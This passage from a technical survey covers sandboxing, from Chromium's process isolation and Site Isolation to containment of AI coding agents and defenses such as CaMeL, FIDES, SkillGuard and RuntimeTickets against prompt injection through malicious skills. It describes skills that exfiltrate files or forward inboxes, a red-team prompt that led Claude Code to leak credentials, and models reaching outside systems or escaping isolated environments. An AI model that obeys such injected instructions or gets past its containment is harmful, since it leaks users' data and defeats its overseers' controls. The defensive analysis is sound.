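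The file picker achieves least privilege without a separate permission dialog, because the user grants the page access to a file by choosing it.

Barth and colleagues assumed that an attacker already knew of an unpatched flaw and could lure people to a malicious site. Both assumptions were reasonable. A domain with a valid certificate cost about $5, and in an earlier study some of the same researchers had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. They wanted the design to stop such an attacker from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files.

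To estimate how well Chromium's sandbox would contain attacks, Barth and colleagues worked out where 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 would have been in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70%) would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox would have contained them. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and the researchers could not place the other five. More sandboxing would not have helped with 8 of those 11, because in those cases the browser passed unchecked input to the operating system. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it was based on other browsers' flaws and made by the people who built Chromium.

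A flaw in Chromium tested the sandbox more directly. After building the sandbox but before releasing the browser, the team learned that a library for reading XML files let a web page request material it should not have been able to see. When they tried to exploit the flaw, the browser kernel refused every request for a file on the user's disk, although nobody had designed it with this flaw in mind. It granted requests for pages on other websites, because rendering engines routinely request them.

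Chromium's sandbox also excluded plug-ins. Barth and colleagues required existing websites to keep working, and existing plug-ins were written to run without restrictions, so Chromium ran them outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. Chromium's sandbox therefore did not contain an applet that escaped Java's.

### Site Isolation

The 2008 design protected the user's files but did not protect websites from each other. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could get the user's cookies for every site. Pages from different sites shared processes, partly because one page can contain a frame from another site, such as an advertisement. The same-origin policy therefore depended on checks inside a process that the attacker might control, much as applet security had depended on a Security Manager inside the same runtime as the applet.

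*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed Chrome so that each rendering process handles only one site. The change was meant to protect against two kinds of attacker. One exploits a bug to take control of the rendering engine and can then send false requests to the browser kernel. The other cannot run forbidden code but can read memory elsewhere in the same process.

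Defending against attacks of the second kind became urgent in 2018, when researchers published Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the work, but the discarded work leaves traces that a program can detect by timing its own operations. A script could use these traces to infer private data in its process even if the browser had no bugs.

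Browser makers first tried to make these attacks harder by giving scripts less precise clocks and changing how browsers compiled JavaScript. Reis and colleagues considered both measures incomplete, and the changes to compilation slowed some programs by up to 15%. Site Isolation is instead designed on the assumption that a script may be able to read everything in its process, so it keeps other sites' private data out of that process. Once Site Isolation was running, Chrome could restore the precise clocks and drop the compilation changes.

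In October 2018, Google measured how much memory the additional processes used by comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows. At the 50th percentile, the number of rendering processes rose by 43.5%, but the browser's total memory use rose only modestly because the same work was spread over more, smaller processes.

| Position among users' measurements | Memory without Site Isolation | Memory with Site Isolation | Increase |
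|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | 12.6% |
| 50th percentile | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12.3% |
| 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 8.6% |

Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Some cases were worse. One page with many frames, tested with no other page open, used 89% more memory. Most of the burden was on Google's engineers, who wrote almost 450,000 lines of code, largely because older rendering engines were built on the assumption that every frame of a page was in the same process.

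Google enabled Site Isolation for all sites on desktop computers in Chrome 67, and on Android in Chrome 77 for sites where users log in, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. People reported nine bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy in the six months before the desktop launch and two in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation mitigated. The numbers are small, and bug hunters may have moved on to other problems. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla was introducing a similar design in Firefox because it had concluded that only the operating system's separation of processes could protect memory against attacks like Spectre.

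The need for compatibility limited the protection here too. Chrome separates sites rather than origins, so `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` can share a process. Pages can still include images and video from other sites, and attackers found ways to steal some of these files. The design also relies on the operating system to keep processes apart.

### What the second boundary adds

Browser engines still have serious bugs. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counts eight Chrome flaws in 2025 that attackers were already exploiting when Google fixed them. On 3 September, Constantin's *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (2026) reported the sixth such flaw of 2026. Less than a week later, Markovic's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) reported another, which Google fixed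 in an update that covered 230 vulnerabilities.

The flaw that Google patched on 3 September was in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* quotes Google as saying that a malicious page could use the flaw to run any code "inside the sandbox". The mathematical guarantees about WebAssembly's design do not cover mistakes in the engine that runs it. Chrome's other boundaries determine how much such a mistake harms the user.

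| Browser design | What an attacker gains by taking over the rendering engine |
|---|---|
| One process for everything | Usually everything the user can do, including opening files |
| Chromium in 2008 | Data from any website the user is logged in to, but not the user's files |
| Chrome with Site Isolation | Data from one site, plus a few unprotected kinds such as images from other sites |

An attacker who wants the files now needs a second flaw, in the browser kernel or the operating system. Well-resourced attackers sometimes have one, so the second boundary makes an attack harder but not impossible. It also gives Google time to release a fix for the first flaw before it leads to stolen files.

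### Boundaries for ordinary programs

A web page's sandbox is too restrictive for most skill scripts. `total.py` needs a Python interpreter and a real folder of receipts, so agents have to use isolation designed for ordinary programs. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much of the host computer's *operating-system kernel* the untrusted code can reach. The kernel, the core of the operating system, opens files and network connections for programs when they make *system calls*. A flaw in the kernel can let code escape any isolation that depends on it.

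An **operating-system sandbox** attaches rules to a process, and the host's kernel enforces them. The usual tool is Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is often combined with seccomp, which blocks selected system calls. Most of these sandboxes are what Pressler calls simple deep sandboxes, since every program inside has the same limits.

A **container** gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, network and list of running programs. Its programs cannot access a file that nobody has put in the container, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel.

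Google's **gVisor** puts a second kernel between a container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor before attacking the host's kernel.

A **virtual machine** behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor shares the physical hardware between virtual machines. Small hypervisors such as Firecracker omit most simulated devices, so their virtual machines start faster and use less memory.

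A **WebAssembly runtime** outside the browser confines each module to its own memory and lets it call only the functions the host program supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the module can't open any.

| Boundary | What the code shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | Almost no delay at start-up and little loss of speed |
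| Container | The kernel, and any folders someone has connected | A short start-up, then nearly full speed |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | A short start-up, but slower system calls, which most affects programs that open many files |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | A kernel to start and memory to reserve, though small ones start in under a second |
| WebAssembly runtime | Usually a process with the host program | Very fast start-up, but someone has to compile the program for WebAssembly |

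The WebAssembly runtime starts quickly because it can run many modules in one process. Sharing a process is a weakness if a module is hostile and the process contains secrets. Spectre led browser makers to stop relying on software alone to separate code within a process. Python scripts are also harder to support, because the Python interpreter and every library they use must work in WebAssembly.

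The strongest boundary can also block what the user wants to do. Barth and colleagues discuss an earlier system that ran the Firefox browser in a virtual machine with no access to the user's files. This protected the files but prevented the user from attaching one to an email. Running an expense skill in such a machine would also protect the user's files, but the skill could not read the receipts it needs to add up.

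### The sandboxes of current agents

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a different boundary for each of the company's main products. In the claude.ai app, code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox on the programmer's computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for Cowork because its users are less likely to understand a shell command well enough to approve it.

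The coding agents need access to the user's own projects, so their defaults are particularly important. The table lists the documented settings of Claude Code in October 2026 and of OpenAI's Codex in June 2026, the latter from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
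| Which addresses can commands reach? | None until someone approves one | None, because network access is off |
| Does it work directly on Windows? | No, only through a Linux layer | Yes |

Both sandboxes cover a skill's scripts when the agent runs them as commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the limits also apply to any program a command starts, so `total.py` cannot escape them by launching something else. Both products make some of the agent's settings folders read-only. In Claude Code these include the skills folders, which stops a sandboxed script from rewriting another skill and affecting later sessions.

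By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. Users can block particular files or hide a credential behind a placeholder. A sandboxed program then receives only the placeholder, and a *proxy*, which relays the program's network traffic, substitutes the real value when the program contacts an approved address.

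Much of the agent remains outside this sandbox. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so preventing commands from reading a file does not prevent the file tool from reading it. *Connectors*, which link an agent to other programs and services such as a mail account, also run outside the sandbox. In Codex, a connector's action may need approval if the connector declares that the action has side effects. Chromium gave plug-ins a similar exemption because they, too, had to reach things that its sandbox would have blocked.

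Cowork has moved in the same direction. Its first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and left code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some had to communicate with other programs on the computer.

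Users who want everything behind one boundary can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the operating-system sandbox to the entire program. Anthropic advises people to do this if they skip permission prompts, because the command sandbox is not enough by itself. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex always runs in a container. The container has access to the network and passwords while it installs the software a project needs. It loses access to the passwords, and by default to the network, before the agent starts work.

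Sandboxes also leave people with fewer permission prompts to answer. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. But isolation can hide an agent from a company's own defences. Security software on an employee's computer cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and for now administrators have to retrieve its logs afterwards.

### Running the expense skill in a sandbox

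Suppose an employee turns on Claude Code's sandbox for commands, starts the agent in the receipts folder and connects a mail account. An attacker has altered the skill without the employee's knowledge. The agent reads `SKILL.md` and the receipts with its own file tools, then runs `total.py` in the sandbox. The script adds up the receipts correctly, but it also opens the employee's tax return, tries to send it to an unfamiliar server, and tries to install a program that starts whenever the computer does.

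With the default settings, the script can read the tax return. It cannot install the program, because that requires writing outside the permitted folders, and it cannot contact the server unless someone approves the address. The agent then sends the expense report through the mail connector, outside the sandbox.

A stricter arrangement would put the whole agent in a container with only the receipts, the skill and the agent's own files. A firewall could then let it connect only to the mail service and the model provider.

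| Attempted harm | Sandbox for commands, default settings | Whole agent in the restricted container |
|---|---|---|
| `total.py` reads the tax return | Possible | Blocked |
| `total.py` sends data to an unfamiliar server | Blocked unless someone approves the address | Blocked |
| `total.py` installs a program on the computer | Blocked | Blocked |
| `SKILL.md` leads the agent to open the tax return with its file tool | Depends on the permission rules | Blocked |
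| The skill deletes or alters receipts | Possible | Possible, unless the folder is read-only |
| The agent emails the receipts to a thief | Possible | Possible |

The tax return is safe because it isn't in the container, and no wording in `SKILL.md`, different model or more persuasive attacker can change that. An administrator can establish which files and servers the agent is able to reach, which restores some of the certainty lost in the move from code to prose.

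In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the agent's own user, so there was little to mark it as malicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would reliably stop this kind of attack.

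The remaining harms come from access that the task requires. A read-only folder, which Anthropic's Cowork offers, would protect the receipts from alteration, but the agent still has to read them. The firewall can confirm that a connection goes to the mail service, but it normally can't determine the message's recipient. In one case, files left Cowork through an address the product needed to function, even though the virtual machine's isolation did not fail.

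A version of `total.py` that sent email by contacting a mail server directly would probably fail in Claude Code's sandbox, even if the employee had approved the server, because the sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy that many programs ignore. The employee could exempt the script from the sandbox, but it would then run with the employee's full access. A better design would leave the arithmetic to a script with no network access and send the message through the connector, where a separate rule can govern it.

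With Site Isolation, Chrome keeps a bank's data out of the process that runs an untrusted page. Starting a new session for the expense claim similarly keeps the employee's tax return apart from the altered skill's instructions. If the employee has just asked the same agent about tax, the contents of the return may still be in its context window along with those instructions, and a container cannot remove text that the model has already read.

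### Why the settings matter as much as the boundary

Anthropic reports that the well-tested boundaries in its products (gVisor, the hypervisors and the operating-system restrictions) held, while the components it had built around them failed. One of these was the proxy that let files leave Cowork. Three flaws in Claude Code also let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project, and even a strong sandbox was no help if the code ran before the protection began.

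Exceptions can weaken a sandbox just as much. Unless an administrator changes the settings, Claude Code runs commands unprotected when its sandbox cannot start, and may ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. If the user has bypassed permission checks, as many do, the retry needs no approval, and commands can reach unapproved network addresses by default. A downloaded project can also include settings that loosen the sandbox in some respects, unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory.

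A user is more likely to have a badly configured sandbox than to face an attacker who can defeat a good one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told otherwise. The strength of the boundary still matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions an OpenAI disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment.

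Site Isolation protected most of Chrome's desktop users because Google turned it on by default and accepted a 9% to 13% increase in memory use, so users did not have to understand Spectre. Based on that precedent, most coding agents will probably come to sandbox commands by default, as Codex already does. Connectors are likely to remain outside the sandbox for longer, and attackers will probably concentrate on them, as they did on Java and other plug-ins after browsers confined ordinary web pages.

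## Limiting what an agent may do and where data may flow

Even in a strict sandbox, an agent running an altered `expense-report` skill can email the receipts to a thief, because the task requires access to both the receipts and the mail account. Two older ideas deal with permissions that a program needs but could misuse. Object capabilities limit each component to the specific resources it has been given. Information-flow control tracks data after a program has read it and restricts where the data can go. Since 2025, researchers have adapted both to AI agents, mainly to defend against prompt injection.

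### Handing over particular resources

In an object-capability system, a program can use a resource only if it holds a reference to that resource, like the capability Hardy wanted for the compiler's debugging file. If `total.py` held a reference only to the receipts folder, it could not open the tax return, even if nobody had written a rule against it.

Google's Caja project, which began in 2007, applied this idea to third-party JavaScript. Caja rewrote each script so that it could use only the objects the surrounding page gave it, such as one rectangle of the screen. Its developers had to keep the rewriting correct as browsers and JavaScript changed. Google archived the project in January 2021 because of known vulnerabilities and a lack of maintenance. Hardened JavaScript, which the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses to confine third-party code, still uses some of Caja's ideas.

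Watson, Anderson and colleagues brought capabilities to ordinary programs in *Capsicum* (2010). A program opens the files it needs, then enters a mode where it can no longer open anything by name. It can then use only the files and connections it already holds or those another program passes to it. The researchers confined Chromium this way with about 100 lines of code. The FreeBSD operating system adopted Capsicum and uses it in many of its standard tools, but Linux did not, so developers who write for several systems can't rely on it. The confinement worked well, but it spread only where someone adapted both the operating system and the programs.

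*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes that a skill's author declare its capabilities as a set of pairs $(r, \ell)$, where $r$ is a type of resource and $\ell$ a level of access. A static check compares the declaration with the skill before installation, and the sandbox later denies any action that needs a pair outside the set. These capabilities are broader than Hardy's because $r$ is a type of resource and not a particular file, so permission to read files would presumably cover the tax return as well as the receipts.

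Capabilities also do little to restrict how an agent combines the resources it holds. A model with references to the receipts and the mail account can email the receipts whenever text in its context window leads it to.

### Following data with labels

Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels along as programs copy and combine the data. In the 1970s, military computer systems used an early version, the Bell–LaPadula model, which barred programs that had read secret files from writing to public ones. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) adapts that model's classifications to skills. It traces the idea through SELinux, which enforces mandatory rules across an operating system, and the research systems Asbestos and HiStar.

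An agent needs two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Suppose the agent writes a message using $n$ pieces of data, and let $S_i$ be the people allowed to read piece $i$. The agent may send the message to a set of recipients $R$ only if

$$R \subseteq S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n .$$

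If the employee and the accounts department may read the receipts, but only the employee may read a medical letter, a message that draws on both can go only to the employee. Its permitted readers are the intersection of the two groups. Java's stack inspection also took an intersection, but of the permissions of the functions still running. A label stays with the data after the code that read the data has finished, which avoids one of the gaps in Java's method.

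Integrity labels combine just as strictly, since a result is trusted only if all of its inputs were. For an agent, this causes the same problem as applying stack inspection to the whole context window. Once the agent has read a stranger's receipt, a strict rule would stop it from sending the report.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from documents. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

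A prompt injection in a receipt can make the second model report the wrong amount, but it can't add a step to the program. The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy and someone has written sensible policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

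*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, but FIDES hides untrusted results from the model. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting.

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
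2. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether any email requests a meeting. It restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. The answer depends on untrusted text, but a policy can allow it because one bit is too small to carry instructions.
4. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner creates the event by passing along that variable, without reading its contents.

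Someone could still send a misleading meeting request, but could not use it to make the agent forward the user's mail. FIDES can also apply different rules to different parts of a request, such as requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing its text to include untrusted material.

FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which prevents forbidden direct transfers of data but not indirect leaks. An observer who sees which tools an agent calls might infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation because preventing indirect leaks would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

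The FIDES evaluation paired each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with the prompt injections for the same application. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, but when policies were enforced, none succeeded against that agent or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| Application | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
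|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered much of the performance that the basic agent lost under strict policies, except in travel, where the policies rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. FIDES also requires additional model calls whenever the planner needs information from hidden text.

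Costa and colleagues recorded no successful attacks, but they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack would come from. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks would come from.

### Simpler rules for designers

Some agents can be secured without an interpreter or a system of labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action once an agent has read it. In the strictest, the model only selects from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data. A third gives each document to a separate model that can return only a limited kind of answer. The loss in completed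 tasks depends on the pattern and the application. The researchers worked through ten example applications instead of measuring that loss with a benchmark.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is simpler still. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. Meta based the rule partly on one that Chromium's developers use for risky code. Meta's rule has no benchmark, and its main drawback is that it takes up the supervisor's attention.

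The `expense-report` skill has all three properties, because it reads receipts from strangers, handles private data and sends email. *Beyond Maliciousness* found a similar combination (private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel) in 628 of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Under Meta's rule, a person would have to approve the expense email, but users already accept nearly all the prompts they see.

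AgentBound, by Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), applies permissions like Android's to servers that connect agents to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for such connections. Each server has a manifest listing the resources it may use, and an enforcement engine blocks everything else. This protects the user even from a malicious server, provided the manifest is narrow and the engine works. The researchers generated manifests automatically for 296 popular servers with about 81% accuracy, and found that enforcement added negligible delay. But a server's manifest stays the same for every task, so it can't stop an approved mail server from sending the wrong message.

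### Why skills do not fit these designs

CaMeL and FIDES separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. A third-party skill is untrusted text meant to instruct the agent, so it fits both categories. Costa and colleagues found the same problem in AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment or account change the user had requested. FIDES was working as intended, but loading a skill also involves reading a file and following its instructions.

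| Design | If the agent treats `SKILL.md` as trusted | If the agent treats it as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A malicious author can influence the plan | The planning model cannot read the instructions it needs |
| FIDES | The author's instructions count as the user's own | Reading them blocks later actions such as sending email |
| Rule of Two | The receipts still count as untrustworthy input, so the email needs supervision | The email needs supervision |

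Li and colleagues likewise conclude that teaching a model to rank instructions by their source can't stop a malicious `SKILL.md` that already sits in the layer the model is supposed to obey. The problem can begin before the agent opens the file, because FIDES assumes that system messages are trustworthy and many agents put every installed skill's description in the system message.

These designs are still useful when the skill itself is trustworthy. If the employee's accounts department wrote and signed `expense-report`, an agent could reasonably treat it as part of the user's request, and CaMeL or FIDES would protect the agent from instructions hidden in receipts. This case resembles IntraApp, the legitimate ActiveX control that malicious pages misused.

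Confidentiality labels can also help against a malicious skill, because they restrict where data goes regardless of who requested it. If the receipts carry a label that allows only the employee and the accounts department to read them, FIDES can block sending them to anyone else, even when the request came from trusted text. However, someone has to label the receipts, and the labels would not stop the skill from deleting them.

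Scripts make the labels harder to use. FIDES gives a tool's result the combined label of everything the tool may have read, which is easy to work out for a calendar tool. But a tool that runs `total.py` without a sandbox could read every file on the computer, so the script's total might be labeled too confidential to send to anyone. A sandbox that lets the script read only the receipts would keep the label accurate.

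### Permissions for each skill

Several systems published in 2026 treat the skill as untrusted and limit what the agent can do while using it. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a manifest of permissions, such as reading files or sending data to the web. Each entry allows an action, forbids it or requires the user's confirmation, and may restrict it to certain folders. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the manifest to the session's permissions and checks every later tool call against them. Before a shell command runs, a small agent reads the command and any scripts it uses, then works out what further permissions they need. SkillGuard would therefore examine `total.py`, which the ordinary loading sequence leaves unread.

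Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from the *Skill-Inject* benchmark. The table gives results for contextual attacks, which resemble legitimate instructions. The number before each arrow is the result without SkillGuard.

| Agent | Successful attacks, of 50 | User's tasks completed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 | 39 → 39 of 42 | 258 → 343 seconds |
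| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 | 40 → 32 of 41 | 190 → 365 seconds |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 | 29 → 29 of 41 | 338 → 193 seconds |

With SkillGuard, the agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. Claude Code became faster because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action, whereas Codex looked for another way. The test automatically approved every permission a skill declared, so careful users might have stopped more attacks. But automatic approval may be fairly realistic, given how often people accept prompts.

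The attacks that got past SkillGuard show the limits of a manifest. One skill for sending email told the agent to forward the whole inbox to another address. Forwarding needs the same permissions as the skill's proper job, so SkillGuard allowed it. A word-processing skill replaced politically sensitive words in a document, using only its permissions to read and write files. Pan and colleagues suggest listing allowed web addresses as well as general permissions. This would help stop skills from sending data to unfamiliar destinations, but not from making harmful edits to files they are supposed to edit.

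Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, argue that even a perfect manifest for each skill would be too coarse, because an action can be proper for one request and excessive for another. Let $a$ be an action and $p$ the user's request. They count the action as over-privileged if

$$\text{sensitive}(a) \land \big(\lnot\,\text{authorised}(a,p) \lor \text{unnecessary}(a,p)\big).$$

An action is unnecessary if the agent can complete the request without it. Emailing the report is excessive if the employee asks only for a total, but proper if the employee is filing a claim. Nobody can tell which case applies by inspecting the skill's folder.

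SkillScope first maps a skill's instructions and code into a graph of actions and flags those that don't match the skill's description. It then generates requests that the skill should handle and runs each one with and without the flagged action. Wu and colleagues confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%). One skill for tracking focused work hours also collected the user's command history and sent data to an outside recipient on Telegram.

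SkillScope can then rewrite a skill so that the agent takes the excessive action only when a request calls for it. In tests, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. The method suits skills by careless authors particularly well, because it repairs a skill instead of rejecting it. But if the new condition is a sentence in `SKILL.md`, the protection presumably depends on the model obeying it.

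Limits on individual skills can also miss harm that arises when skills are combined. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) records what each skill can receive, produce and affect, then looks for dangerous paths between skills. For example, `expense-report` might save its totals in a shared folder and a second skill might publish everything in that folder, though neither would be harmful alone. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) list unsafe combinations of harmless skills as a separate kind of attack.

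### Who writes the permissions

Java's history suggested that people would find permission lists too much work and grant everything. The nearest equivalent to such a list in the Agent Skills standard is the `allowed-tools` field, which does not restrict a skill. *Beyond Maliciousness* found that only 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 skills whose metadata it could read declared any tools. It then compared those declarations with what each skill appeared able to do, judging by its files.

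| Declaration | Skills, of 770 |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 166 |
| Leaves out at least one capability | 300 |
| Includes at least one the skill does not need | 147 |
| Does both | 157 |

In their declarations, skill authors mostly left out running commands and contacting the network, and tended to list file reading when the skill did not need it. Android developers usually asked for too much instead. The likely reason for the difference is that Android blocked anything an app had not requested, while a skill loses nothing by leaving a tool out. On ClawHub, 88% of the declarations left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

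These figures come from a company's own scanner, which used a language model to infer each skill's capabilities, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Skill authors also have little reason to declare permissions accurately at present. If agents enforced the declarations, authors would quickly notice missing permissions because their skills would stop working. They might then request more permissions than they need, as Android developers did.

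Li and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent for compulsory manifests. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, had to declare every operation they offered in a formal, binding manifest, and reviewers checked each plugin before publication. OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024 after little use. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the programming skill the manifest required and partly to the limited range of things a plugin could do. Anyone who can write a page of instructions can write a skill, and a compulsory manifest would remove some of that advantage.

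If authors won't write the manifest, a language model could. The evidence so far is mixed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) studied how well models choose tools and files for the helper agents they direct. For the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 59.9% of the tool permissions and 35.4% of the file permissions it granted were appropriate. Training on examples derived from skills raised these figures to 73.3% and 59.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 45.0% to 56.6%, so narrower permissions need not make an agent less useful. But two in five file permissions were still wrong, and these figures don't count permissions that the model should have granted and didn't. The paper also cites AuthBench, a benchmark on which coding agents often granted inappropriate permissions and omitted necessary ones.

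Much stronger models exist, and they will probably draft better manifests. People can also write consistent manifests when they have a clear vocabulary and enough time. Two of SkillGuard's researchers wrote them independently and agreed closely, with an average of 7.4 permissions per skill. But their manifests seem to have been incomplete in places, and missing permissions may explain much of Codex's drop from 40 completed tasks to 32.

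### Whether a system can tell which skill caused an action

Enforcing permissions for individual skills requires tracing what led to a request. Java can use the call stack for this, but a context window has no equivalent. The published systems work around this in different ways.

SkillGuard checks a request against the whole session's permissions. If the employee uses `expense-report` and then a skill that may post to the web, the session has both skills' permissions from then on. Starting a new session for each skill would avoid this, but people often want to combine skills.

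FIDES treats every text in the context window as something that may have influenced the model, which is safe but blocks many legitimate actions. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method by other researchers, which FIDES does not use. It looks for the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so the new response needs only their labels. Of the methods here, this comes closest to reconstructing a call stack, but it requires extra work by the model.

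SkillScope traces actions back to lines in a skill, but only by analysing and testing the skill before the employee uses it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes listing, for every run, the skills an agent used, their versions and the permission decisions that applied. It warns that attribution is unreliable when this information is scattered across ordinary logs. Such a list would help an investigator, but it would show that a skill was active when the agent sent an email, not that the skill's instructions caused the email.

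None of these systems can reliably identify which text caused a request at the time it is made. Java had a similar problem, but agents are in a worse position. The systems that work best instead check what data is leaving the computer and where it is going.

### A ticket for the expense skill

Gao, Liu and He (2026) take that approach in *RuntimeTickets*. They assume that an attacker may have written every byte of the skill, and they replace the general permission to send data with a *ticket* for one task. The ticket specifies the recipient, the content and how much the agent may send.

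Suppose the company lets its agents send data to two servers, the accounts department's and a travel agency's. The employee asks the agent to file a claim. In this example the agent uploads the report to the accounts server instead of emailing it, because RuntimeTickets identifies recipients by server.

1. The company's software records what the task should deliver: one upload to the accounts server, in a form that a checking program accepts as an expense report.
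2. A language model reads this record, the list of permitted servers and the skill's instructions, and drafts the ticket. It cites the lines of `SKILL.md` that each condition addresses.
3. Ordinary software rejects any draft that permits a server outside the company's list. It also tests the draft with sample uploads and then freezes it.
4. While the skill runs, all network traffic passes through a gate that applies the ticket. The gate does not use a language model.
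5. Afterwards, another program reads a protected log and reports whether the run met each condition.

Let $s$ be the accounts server and $L$ the permitted amount, here one upload. For each attempt to send something, let $r$ be the recipient, $x$ the content, $n$ the amount and $N$ the amount the agent has already sent. The gate requires

$$r = s, \qquad \text{valid}(x), \qquad N + n \le L .$$

| Attempted upload | Result | Reason |
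|---|---|---|
| The expense report to the accounts server | Allowed | It meets all three conditions |
| The expense report to the travel agency | Refused | Wrong recipient |
| The tax return to the accounts server | Refused | Not a valid expense report |
| A second expense report to the accounts server | Refused | The agent has used its one upload |
| Anything to a thief's server | Refused | The company never permitted that server |
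| Encrypted content that the gate can't read | Held back | The gate cannot check it |

A malicious `SKILL.md` may mislead the model that drafts the ticket, but the ticket can only narrow what the company already permits. At worst, a successful deception leaves the agent with every permission on the company's general list. This limit addresses the earlier worry about letting a model write permissions from an attacker's text.

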